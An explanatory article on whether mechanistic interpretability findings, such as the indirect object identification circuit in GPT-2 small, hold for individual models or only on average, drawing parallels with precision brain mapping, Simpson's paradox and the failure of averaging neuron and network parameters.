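# Whether interpretability findings hold for individual AI models or only in aggregate

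## What does it mean for a finding to hold for one model or for many?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. Nobody writes down the method a trained network uses to solve a problem, so researchers try to work it out afterwards. Typically, they identify some parts of a network and the job those parts do. For example, they might find that a few parts of a particular language model pick the right name to finish a sentence.

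Interpretability findings usually rest on pooled evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older research into why a model made a particular decision with mechanistic research into how a model solves a whole class of problems. Studying a class of problems requires many examples, and researchers commonly average over them. They also tend to run the examples through just one trained network. Many published results therefore describe an average in a single network, and further tests are needed to establish whether they also describe each example or any other network.

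### The parts of a transformer

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this design in terms that later circuit research adopted. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in.

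Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can read information from the stream at the second word and add it to the stream at the last. One part of a head's calculation determines which positions it reads from, and the other determines what it copies from them. MLP blocks contain the network's neurons and work on each position separately. After the final layer, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit gives a token a higher probability of being next.

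Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to better predict the next token. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, most importantly the starting weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one point in training, and a fine-tune is an existing network trained further on new data. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, its initial weights and its training data. Two models that differ in any of these are different instances, however similarly they behave.

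Engineers build heads, MLP blocks and neurons into a model, but its computation need not divide along the same lines. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also speak of features. In *Zoom In*, an essay on image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a number that depends on the input, and propose that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. One example is a curve detector, whose value is high when a patch of the image contains a curve at a certain angle. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In such cases, a direction across several neurons may match a single property more closely than any one neuron does. Researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders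 to look for these directions.

*Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Researchers who study language models often use a coarser definition, in which a circuit is made of attention heads and MLP blocks. Under both definitions, a circuit is a small part of the network that researchers think produces one behaviour.

### The indirect object identification circuit

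The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied how it is performed by GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, and scored each prompt by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

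A simple way to do the task is to list the names in the sentence, delete any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that appear to carry out this method. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to the name mover heads, which makes them attend less to John. The name mover heads, which are in the late layers, then copy the name they attend to into the output. Other classes support this process or even work against it. Backup name movers, for example, take over the copying only when the regular name movers are disabled.

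Activation patching is the basic experiment behind such a map. An activation is what a component outputs on a given input, and patching copies it from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers start with the prompt above and a corrupted copy in which Mary does the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John". They run the network on the original and save its activations, then run it on the corrupted copy while overwriting one head's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts back towards "Mary", that head carries information about the difference between the two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines the size of the effect as the difference in performance between the corrupted and patched runs. The experiment cannot detect anything the two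 prompts have in common, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that its results don't support claims about behaviour outside the chosen range of prompts.

Researchers ablate a component, or switch it off, to see what the network loses. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set, in their case sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the information that a name should come next. The choice of ablation affects which components end up in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a researcher who also wants to capture the mechanism that makes the network produce a name at all should ablate to zero instead.

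Faithfulness measures how well the circuit performs on its own. Wang and colleagues ablated the heads outside the circuit and measured the average logit difference again. The full model's average, F(M), was 3.56, and the circuit's average, F(C), differed from it by 0.46, so the circuit alone recovered 87% of the full model's performance. Some later papers instead report the ratio F(C)/F(M), where 1 is ideal.

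### Three generalisations in one sentence

Almost every word of the natural summary of this work, "GPT-2 small has an IOI circuit", can lead readers to conclude more than the experiment showed.

"IOI" covers every sentence of this kind, but the 87% is an average over prompts. Suppose the full model scored 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit alone scored 7 on one and 0 on the other. The average would still be 87.5%. The real results are somewhat similar, since Miller and colleagues found the circuit faithful on average but not on many single prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also reports that GPT-2 small solves only 79.7% of the prompts. That is well below the 99.3% above, which only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one. An account of how the network finds the right answer doesn't apply to the remaining fifth of prompts.

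An average result is an even weaker guide to a single case when the prompt's wording changes. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the prompt, so that both names occurred twice. The three-step method, which deletes every repeated name, should then fail because no name is left. GPT-2 small still favoured the right name about 89% of the time. The original circuit on its own did better than the full model, with a faithfulness ratio of 1.29, and of 2.59 when Mary occurred three times. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation procedure, which happened to cut off the misleading inputs. When they searched for a circuit again on the new prompts, they found all the original heads with some extra connections, so the list of heads carried over to the new wording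 even though the three-step method did not.

"GPT-2 small" names both an architecture and the particular set of weights that OpenAI released. Wang and colleagues studied those weights. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott says that if someone retrained a model with another seed, there would be basically no reason to expect the same numbered heads to do the same job. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary because the heads work in parallel and their outputs are added together, so swapping two heads along with their weights would not change the network's behaviour. A looser claim, such as that some heads somewhere copy the right name, might still hold after retraining.

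He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of that looser claim in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They compared OpenAI's GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in seed. All six solve the task with 98.9 to 99.8% accuracy. For each model, they looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They did this by replacing the heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs from a prompt where the other name is correct, then checking whether the model switched its answer. This method counts only the heads at the end of the chain, so the numbers are far below 26. At a success threshold of 90%, OpenAI's model needs three heads and each of the other five needs two. That difference can't be attributed to the seed alone, because OpenAI's model also had a different training recipe and different training text. Among the five models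 that differ only in seed, agreement depends on the threshold. All five need two heads at 90%, but at 95% some need two and others need three.

A finding about one model may hold only for a particular stage of its training. In one of the language models that He and colleagues followed through its checkpoints, the smallest sufficient set at the 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. Fine-tuning can also change which heads contribute. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on IOI sentences. The original heads kept their roles and performed them more strongly, and additional heads took part. One backup name mover became a regular name mover within three passes through the data, as its direct contribution to the answer rose from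 0.4 to 1.8. A map of the released weights would still be a fair guide to the fine-tuned model, but an incomplete one.

A finding may extend from the average to each prompt, from one training run to others, or from one checkpoint to later versions, and it can do one of these without the others. For example, a circuit could be exact on every prompt in one network but missing from a network trained with a different seed. It is also possible for an average to recur in every seed without describing any single prompt. Neuroscientists have met this problem in brain scans pooled over many people, which led some of them to precision mapping, the intensive study of one brain at a time. Whether a finding generalizes can also depend on the kind of claim it makes. As the altered IOI prompts show, a claim about components may hold where a claim about the algorithm fails, and the same could be true of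 claims about features or about a whole representation, meaning all the activations in a layer taken together.

### Claims about a case and claims about a class

Trott applies two terms from psychology to part of this problem. An idiographic claim describes an individual case, and a nomothetic claim describes a class. "Head 9 in layer 9 of OpenAI's GPT-2 small copies names" is idiographic, while "Transformers trained on English text develop heads that copy names" is nomothetic. To support the second claim, a researcher needs a reasonable sample from a population of models. Trott argues that interpretability researchers mostly want to make nomothetic claims but have no clear idea of what a representative sample of language models would be.

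Generalisability would still be a concern if interpretability were idiographic, meaning that it studied models as individual cases, though Trott grants that it would not be. An auditor who has to judge one deployed model may not need to generalise from one training run to others. But the auditor still has to generalise from a limited set of prompts and whichever checkpoint was available to prompts nobody tried and perhaps to next month's update.

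The boldest claim in the field about models in general is the universality hypothesis. Olah and colleagues stated it in 2020 as the last of three claims they called speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that a few simple features, such as curve detectors, kept appearing in image networks of different designs. They also warned that two features can be correlated without being the same feature, as a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector might be. They still suspected that the hypothesis was true.

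Olah and colleagues thought circuit research could survive in a different form if universality were false. If universality holds in the strongest sense, researchers can draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". That concern applies to later versions of a model as much as to other training runs, because a detailed map of one model is of little use if its successor arranges things differently. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch.

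Wang and colleagues expected much of what they learned from GPT-2 small to apply to other models. They compared their close study of it to work on model organisms in biology, where findings in one species prove useful for others. They first looked at GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family. There too, a small set of heads acted directly on the output, but not all of those heads attended to the two names, and the team suspected that the heads were doing something more complicated than the name movers in GPT-2 small.

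## Why did neuroscience turn from average brains to single brains?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen levels. In a task scan, researchers look for places where the signal gets stronger while a person does something, such as reading sentences. In a resting-state scan, the person lies still, and researchers look for places whose signals rise and fall together. They call this correlation functional connectivity, and a set of regions with strongly correlated signals a network. A network usually has patches in several distant parts of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

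Until about 2015, most maps of brain networks described an average over many people. Some neuroscientists then turned to precision mapping, which involves scanning a few people for many hours each. They found that the average map contained features that hardly anyone has and lacked others that almost everyone has.

### How researchers make a group map

To make a group map, researchers warp each person's brain image to fit a template, a standard brain with a standard pattern of folds, then average the measurements at each point across the group. The practice is older than fMRI. *Parallel Interdigitated Distributed Networks within the Individual Estimated by Intrinsic Functional Connectivity* (Braga and Buckner, 2017) explains that it was necessary in positron emission tomography, an earlier technique, because radiation exposure prevented researchers from repeatedly scanning the same person.

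fMRI involves no such radiation, but its signal is noisy. Gordon, Laumann and colleagues (2017), in *Precision functional mapping of individual human brains*, point out that 5 to 20 minutes of data are too few to map one brain precisely. Researchers therefore pooled short scans from dozens or even thousands of people, which cancels much of the noise and leaves what the people have in common. Interpretability researchers, who average mostly to describe a whole class of inputs, don't face this difficulty, because they can record a model's activations exactly and as often as they like.

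A group map is accurate only to the extent that the same point on the template has the same function in everyone. Braga and Buckner describe two ways this assumption fails. People's brains fold differently, and warping corrects for that imperfectly. The borders between functional areas also vary in position, size and shape from person to person, even relative to the folds, so averaging would blur them even if software aligned everyone's folds perfectly.

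In an article from the Beckman Institute, the neuroscientist Zach Ladwig compares an average brain to an average of ten photographs of faces. Eyes and mouths come out clearly because they are in much the same place on everyone, while eyebrows and hairlines blur.

Du, DiNicola and colleagues (2024) note in *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* that researchers who study vision and movement had long mapped people one at a time, and that individuals were mapped this way even in the first report of resting-state connectivity. Averaging took over mainly in research on the association cortex, the large areas involved in language, memory and planning, where people also differ a great deal.

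### Long scans of a few people

Researchers could see that individual maps differed from the average, but they had good reason to ignore the differences, because with a short scan nobody can tell an unusual brain from a bad measurement. Gordon and Nelson (2021) recall that the individual maps in their own earlier work "often appeared noisy and strange, and we did not trust them". They changed their minds when they saw datasets with so much data per person that noise could no longer explain the odd features.

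The first of these datasets came from one person, whom researchers scanned repeatedly for more than a year. Laumann and colleagues (2015) mapped that person's brain in *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain*. The map was reproducible and matched the areas that became active when the person did tasks, but one person could have been a special case.

In 2017, Gordon and colleagues collected five hours of resting-state data and six hours of task data from each of ten adults. They started every scan at midnight, partly to save money. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, scanner time cost $50 an hour after midnight, compared with $600 or more during the day.

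The team used the long recordings to test how much data a reliable map needs. They repeatedly drew a sample of a given length from one person's data and compared it with a separate 70 minutes from the same person. With less than ten minutes, agreement was poor on most measures. With 30 minutes, the pattern of connections correlated above 0.85 with the comparison data, and with 90 minutes the assignment of regions to networks was fairly stable too. These figures exclude one participant who kept falling asleep in the scanner and whose data stayed unreliable.

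All ten people had the main parts of the well-known networks in roughly the expected places, but the group map missed several smaller features that half or more of them shared. For example, seven of the ten had a patch of the salience network low on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, where textbooks place a core part of the default network, a set of regions that group studies had treated as a single system. In one participant, two neighbouring points in this area were connected to quite different parts of the brain, but in the average of all ten people, the same two points had almost identical connections.

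The average also had an overall layout that none of the ten shared. Gordon and colleagues drew each brain as a diagram that places strongly connected regions close together. In the diagram of the average, two networks involved in control and attention were in the middle, with the others around them. In eight of the individual brains, the association networks formed a ring with no particular network at the centre, and in the other two they formed a line. The diagrams depend on how strong a connection has to be before it counts, but these differences held at all but the most extreme thresholds. The average came from these same ten people, so the mismatch can't be due to comparing them with a different population.

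Braga and Buckner found that the default network was partly a product of averaging. They scanned four people 24 times each, using half of each person's sessions to look for patterns and the other half to test them. In one person's data, two neighbouring points in the left frontal lobe belonged to two separate networks, both of which resembled the default network. The other three people had the same pair. The two networks have patches side by side in at least eight parts of the cortex, and only one of them is linked to a memory region called the parahippocampal cortex. Braga and Buckner then ran 20 statistical tests on the unused sessions, one for each of five brain areas in each person, and all 20 distinguished the two networks. Because the exact positions of the patches vary between people, averaging merges the two networks into one.

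Sometimes the feature does appear in the average, but researchers overlook it. Since the 1930s, textbooks have depicted the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, as a continuous map of the body from foot to face. *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues, 2023) found that three regions interrupt this map, alternating with the areas for the foot, hand and mouth. These regions are connected to one another and to a network involved in controlling actions, and they seem to help plan whole-body movements.

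The pattern was present in every adult the team had scanned intensively. The team then looked for it in group averages from the three largest fMRI datasets, which together cover about 50,000 people, and found it there too. It had always been visible in the averages if only the strongest connections were kept, but it was much clearer in single brains, and researchers recognised it in the averages only after they knew what to look for.

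### The lateral prefrontal cortex in ten people

The most direct comparison of group and individual maps concerns the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front and side of the brain important for planning and reasoning. On group maps it looks like a broad, general-purpose area, much of it occupied by one network, the frontoparietal network. Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2025), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, suspected that averaging produced this appearance. They collected about two hours of resting-state data and six hours of task data from each of ten people. The journal version (2026) has the same main figures and adds a replication in another dataset.

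They first had to show that the differences between individual maps were real, so they split each person's resting-state data in two and made a map from each half. They compared maps using the Dice score, which is twice the area that two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 means the regions coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap. The average score was 0.79 for maps from two halves of one person's data and 0.34 for maps from different people.

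A score of 0.34 between people could reflect poor measurements, but then two maps of the same person should disagree about as much. The gap between the two scores indicates a real difference between people. Ladwig and colleagues ran this test on only two of their ten participants, the two who had completed extra scans. The result shows that the method can produce stable individual maps, but it provides less evidence about how stable the other eight participants' maps are. A similar test could be run on AI models by mapping each model twice, on separate sets of prompts, and checking whether the two maps of one model agree better than maps of different models.

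Next, they compared all ten maps with a group map made from 37 other people. On the group map, the frontoparietal network took up 36% of the lateral prefrontal cortex and included one large, unbroken region. In the individuals it took up 25% on average, often in several separate pieces, and only one of the ten had the large region. Using different people for the group map might have explained some of the discrepancy, but the result held with another standard group atlas.

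The individual maps also shared a feature that the group map lacked. A patch of the cingulo-opercular network, which helps to control actions, lies towards the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex. On the group map, this patch borders the frontoparietal network on one side and two other networks on the opposite side. On the individual maps, it also bordered a small patch of the language network in front and a small patch of the dorsal attention network behind. All ten people had the dorsal attention patch, and nine had the language patch. The tenth person still had connections to the language network at the expected spot.

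A simplified example shows how one procedure can cause both errors. A strip of cortex is divided into ten squares, and each of ten people has a language patch in a different square and frontoparietal cortex in the other nine. Every square is therefore frontoparietal in nine of the ten people. A map that gives each square its most common label will leave out the language patch and show an unbroken frontoparietal strip that none of the ten people has. Real group maps average connections instead of counting labels, but small features whose position varies between people disappear from them in much the same way.

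The preprint concluded from this that averaging "can produce features that do not reflect the organization of any individual participant". The journal version's discussion omits that sentence. It slightly exaggerates the result in this dataset, since one person did have the large frontoparietal region. It fits the 2017 diagrams better, where none of the ten brains had the layout of their average.

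The replication is important because Ladwig and colleagues found the shared patches by eye, and a person who searches ten complicated maps for a common pattern may well find one by chance. The replication used resting-state scans of six other people, made on a more powerful scanner, and five of the six had the three-network pattern. Their frontoparietal networks were also smaller than the group map would suggest, averaging 24% of the region.

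Some features were found only in certain people. Four of the ten had a patch of the language network in the middle of what the group map labels as frontoparietal territory. The team used the task data to check whether these patches were real. The patches responded when the person read or listened to language but not during a test of spatial memory, while nearby frontoparietal patches did the opposite. Matching locations in the other six people showed no such preference for language. Averaging all ten people would make the area appear to do a bit of both, even though the boundary is sharp in each person.

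Each participant did eight tasks that required concentration or working memory, which let the researchers measure how much individuality matters in this region. The activity maps of one person doing different tasks had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.27 for maps of different people doing the same task. The location of the activity thus depended more on the person than on the task.

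People differed less when Ladwig and colleagues compared whole networks instead of single points on the cortex. They concluded that people mostly use the same networks for these tasks but have them in different places. Whether two brains work alike therefore depends partly on the level of comparison. The same is true of two AI models in which attention heads with different index numbers do the same job.

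### What ten people cannot show

Precision mapping is expensive, which keeps samples small. Ladwig and colleagues imaged each of their ten participants for more than ten hours, which would cost over $100,000 in total at the rate of about $1,000 an hour given in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022). They acknowledge that ten people are too few to establish how common a feature is. If a quarter of all people lacked the dorsal attention patch, a random sample of ten would have about a 6% chance of including none of them. If three people in ten had the large frontoparietal region, such a sample would include at most one of them about 15% of the time. The participants were also all right-handed and between 18 and 33 years old, so the results may not hold for older people or for those with psychiatric disorders.

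Small samples are a much worse problem for researchers who want to link differences between brains to differences in behaviour. They might ask whether people with a stronger connection between two brain regions do better on cognitive tests. Marek and colleagues examined such links in three large datasets with about 50,000 people in total. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the typical correlation between a brain measure and a psychological one was 0.01 in size, close to zero. Only the strongest 1% of links exceeded 0.06, and the largest that held up in new data was 0.16.

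The typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues found that in a sample of that size, chance alone can shift a correlation by as much as 0.52 in either direction, so two teams studying the same link can come to opposite conclusions. Small studies also tend to overestimate the strength of links, because a weak link reaches statistical significance in a small sample only if chance inflates it, and journals prefer to publish significant results. In samples of fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of the significant links held up in a second sample of the same size. Detecting the strongest 1% of links reliably, with a strict correction for the number of links tested, would take around 9,500 people.

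Other researchers dispute how general these numbers are. *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* (Spisak, Bingel and Wager, 2023) argues that studies can manage with fewer people if they combine measurements from many brain regions into one prediction. Marek and colleagues had also found stronger links with such methods, with correlations of up to 0.39 in new data, but they still wanted samples in the thousands. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) points to improvements in study design, and *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies* (Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet, 2025) reports a bias in the kind of analysis that produces such estimates. The exact sample size needed is therefore open to argument, but 25 people are clearly too few to measure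 a correlation of 0.06.

Marek and colleagues explicitly exempt precision mapping from their criticism, and several of them, including Laumann, had worked on the ten-person study of 2017. They write that repeated scans of one person can produce a precise map of that person's brain, and they recommend that neuroscientists study changes within people wherever possible, because the effects are larger and the measurements more reliable. Studying variation across a population requires a sample of thousands, but such a sample doesn't show how any one brain is laid out. A correlation across people can even have the opposite sign to the correlation within each person.

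### Combining long scans with large samples

Most researchers who favour precision mapping want to combine it with large datasets. One approach is to discover a feature in a few people and then look for it in many, as Gordon and colleagues did with the motor cortex. Du and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale. They developed their mapping method on two people, each scanned 31 times, and then applied it unchanged to 15 new people, so that they could not adjust it to suit the brains they tested it on.

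Another approach is to map each person's brain individually and pool the results afterwards. Hermosillo, Moore and colleagues (2024) did this for more than 9,900 people in *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities*. For every point in the brain, they calculated the proportion of people in whom it belongs to a given network. Where the proportion is high, researchers can safely treat people alike at those points. When they restricted an analysis of how brain differences relate to cognitive ability to such points, the results were more reproducible than with regions from a group map.

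Few large studies have the 40 to 60 minutes of data per person that a precise map may require. Hermosillo and colleagues managed with ten minutes, in part by matching each point's connections to the closest network on a list of known ones. That list came from group data. The method can find a listed network in an unusual place, but it can't discover one that isn't on the list. For example, it would not have split the default network in two unless someone had already listed the halves separately.

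*Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex* (Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) used long scans of 27 people and found that much of the association cortex consists of small patches linked in chains. All 27 people had such chains, but most of the chains could not be made out in an average of shorter scans from 1,015 people. The researchers therefore scored how chain-like each point's connections were, separately for each of those 1,015 people and for each of 3,928 children in another study, and then averaged the scores. The resulting maps closely resembled the one from the 27 people, with correlations of 0.83 for the first dataset and 0.78 for the children. The shorter scans had contained information about the chains, but averaging the scans before looking for chains had removed it.

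## When does an average describe none of the things averaged?

A correct average can describe none of the things averaged. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because the problem isn't noise. Averaging can blur a feature that every person has if its location varies between people. The trend across people's averages can be the opposite of the trend within each person. Averaging several working designs can also produce one that fails.

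### Blur

The group maps in the previous section failed mostly because averaging blurred them. In the earlier example, ten people each had a language patch in a different square of a ten-square strip. If a patch counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the mean map has a value of 0.1 in every square. No individual has a value of 0.1 in any square, and a researcher who looks for squares above 0.5 will find no patch. Scanning 10,000 people with the same spread of positions would produce the same flat map.

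The mean map's ten values add up to 1, which is the correct number of patches per person. But ten people with faint language activity along the whole strip would produce the same map. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look for patches in each person first and then average the findings, as Gordon and colleagues did with their chains.

An average can show a combination of features that no individual has. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) gives the example of a brain-imaging study whose average shows two active areas, although some people activated only one area and the rest only the other. If half the group activates each area at a strength of 2, the average shows both areas at a strength of 1. An average over prompts could similarly make two attention heads appear to work together, even if the model never relies on both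 for the same prompt.

### Reversal

Suppose three typists each take a slow typing test and a fast one. The first makes 8 errors at 30 words a minute and 10 at 40. The second makes 5 errors at 50 words a minute and 7 at 60, and the third makes 2 at 70 and 4 at 80. Each typist makes two more errors when typing faster. But their averages are 9 errors at 35 words a minute, 6 at 55 and 3 at 75, so the faster typists make fewer errors. Both trends are real, but a typist who sped up because of the second would make more errors.

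The arithmetic shows why neither trend constrains the other. Covariance is positive when two quantities rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises. Over a set of individuals with equally many measurements each, it splits into two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the individuals' means + average covariance within individuals

For the typists, this is −35 = −40 + 5. The −40 depends only on how the typists differ from one another and the 5 only on how each typist varies, so the two can have opposite signs. This kind of reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

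Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, found reversals of this kind in brain scans of 4,423 children aged nine or ten. The children pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back if a stop signal appeared, as it did on 60 of 360 trials. Children with slower average reactions had more activity in the default mode network than children with faster ones. But when an individual child reacted more slowly than usual, activity in that network tended to fall.

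The two analyses measured brain activity somewhat differently, which could have produced a reversal by itself. The comparison between children used the difference in activity between successful stops and ordinary button presses, while the other analysis used activity on individual trials. The team therefore repeated the comparison between children with three other measures of activity. Besides reaction time, they also looked at three quantities estimated with a model of the task. The two levels of analysis disagreed in all 16 combinations of measure and quantity, though in some cases one level showed a link and the other showed almost none.

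The "within a child" result is also an average over thousands of children, so it can hide differences between them. One of the estimated quantities was the time a child needs to cancel a response. Over the whole sample, this time had no significant trial-to-trial link to activity in the default mode network, because opposite effects in two groups roughly cancelled out. Slower stopping was associated with less activity in the 1,936 children who increasingly expected a stop signal the longer they went without one, and with more activity in the 2,487 whose expectation fell instead.

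The psychologist Peter Molenaar borrowed the term "ergodic" from physics to describe processes for which results about a population also apply to its members. A process is ergodic if many individuals at one moment show the same statistics as one individual over time. In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) list two requirements. The process must be stationary, meaning its statistical properties don't change over time, and the population must be homogeneous, meaning every individual has the same properties, including the same mean. The typists all respond to speed in the same way, but they fail the second requirement because their averages differ, which is enough to reverse the trend. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell argue that psychological processes rarely meet these conditions.

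A released AI model comes closer than a person does to meeting the first requirement, stationarity, because its weights no longer change. Its behaviour is stationary as long as the prompts keep coming from the same source. A model's behaviour isn't stationary across the checkpoints of a training run. Researchers have to test whether models trained from different seeds are homogeneous. For example, models with a stronger name-copying head might be better at indirect object identification even if, within each model, that head is most active on the prompts the model gets wrong. Mistry and colleagues suggest that nonergodicity may matter for interpreting artificial networks, but their data come only from children.

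### Incompatible solutions

A neuron's conductances measure how easily different ions pass through its membrane, and they determine how it fires. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) reports measurements of three conductances in the same identified neuron from 22 crab preparations. The highest values were about three to four times the lowest, although neurons of this type have a characteristic firing pattern. Researchers commonly simulate such a neuron using the mean of each conductance.

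To test this practice, the team built 2,000 model neurons and chose five conductances for each at random. Of these, 164 fired in bursts of a single spike. The team then built another neuron from the mean conductances of the 164, and it fired in bursts of three spikes. Of 500 more neurons with conductances within about one standard deviation of that mean, only 28% fired in single-spike bursts.

Two of the conductances explain the failure. To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium conductance to produce it and enough of one type of potassium conductance to reset the cell after the first. A single-spike neuron has too little of at least one. Plotted by sodium and potassium conductance, the single-spike neurons therefore form an L along the two axes. One had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, and another had 50 and 100. A neuron halfway between them, at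 225 and 60, has a fair amount of both. A model neuron close to that point did fire several spikes per burst, though its other conductances also differed.

Measuring one conductance at a time would not have revealed the problem, because neither the sodium values nor the potassium values fell into two separate groups. The L appears only when a researcher measures both in the same cell. Averaging did work for the neurons that fired several spikes. For instance, a neuron with the mean conductances of all the three-spike neurons also fired three spikes. Averaging fails when the mean lies outside the region that the working examples occupy, even if that region is in one piece, as the L is. A neuron could keep firing single spikes while its conductances changed gradually from one arm to the other, provided they followed the L instead of a straight line.

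Whole circuits can produce the same behavior in even more ways. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a three-cell circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern that drives muscles in a lobster's stomach. They varied the strengths of seven connections and used five or six versions of each cell. They compared each simulated rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst. Only 452,516 of the circuits, or 2.2%, were within the natural range on all 15. These circuits included every combination of cell versions, and six of the seven connections appeared at every strength tested, from zero to the maximum. The seventh was almost always weak, so producing a natural rhythm did constrain part of the circuit.

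Prinz and colleagues did not average their circuits, and variety alone doesn't make averaging fail. If the settings of the working circuits filled a region without dents or holes, a circuit with the average settings would work too. The simulations also can't establish that real animals use such different settings, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is the right way to find out whether they do. Later measurements did confirm that the parts vary. Marder reports that single conductances in identified neurons differ two- to sixfold between animals.

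Individuals with different solutions can behave alike until conditions change. Marder describes crabs whose pyloric rhythms all look normal at 11°C but break down in different ways in extreme heat. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Turner, Dabholkar and Barak found something similar in artificial networks. They trained 400 small networks on each of three tasks. In one task, a network had to wait as long as the gap between two signals before responding. Some networks timed the gap and the response with the same sequence of internal states, while others used a separate sequence for each. Networks with identical training settings could differ in this way and perform equally well, but their outputs often diverged when the gap was longer than those in training.

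### Averaging the weights of two networks

The same failure occurs in a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input, x, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. With hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

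If x is 3, the hidden units produce 3 and 0, and the output is 3. If x is −3, they produce 0 and 3, and the output is −3.

Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes both the hidden weights and the output weights to (−1, 1). The sum has the same two terms in a different order, so this copy also computes x. But if we average the weights of the two networks, every weight is 0, and the output is 0 for every input. Averaging their outputs instead gives x, since (x + x)/2 = x.

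Other mixtures of the two sets of weights fail too. A network that is a fraction t of the way from the first set to the second computes (1 − 2t)²x. Its output shrinks to x/4 a quarter of the way along, reaches 0 in the middle, and returns to x at the other end. Researchers call the highest extra error along such a line the loss barrier.

The swap works because reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, never changes what a network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! possible orders (the product of all whole numbers up to n). *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 equivalent versions, compared with perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. The seed determines which version a training run arrives at, so two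 runs could find the same solution with weights that look unrelated.

Aligning the units of two networks before averaging them undoes such reordering. In the small example, swapping the second network's units back gives an average that computes x again. In large networks, an algorithm has to work out which units correspond. Ainsworth and colleagues used such algorithms to merge two independently trained image-recognition networks without any loss barrier.

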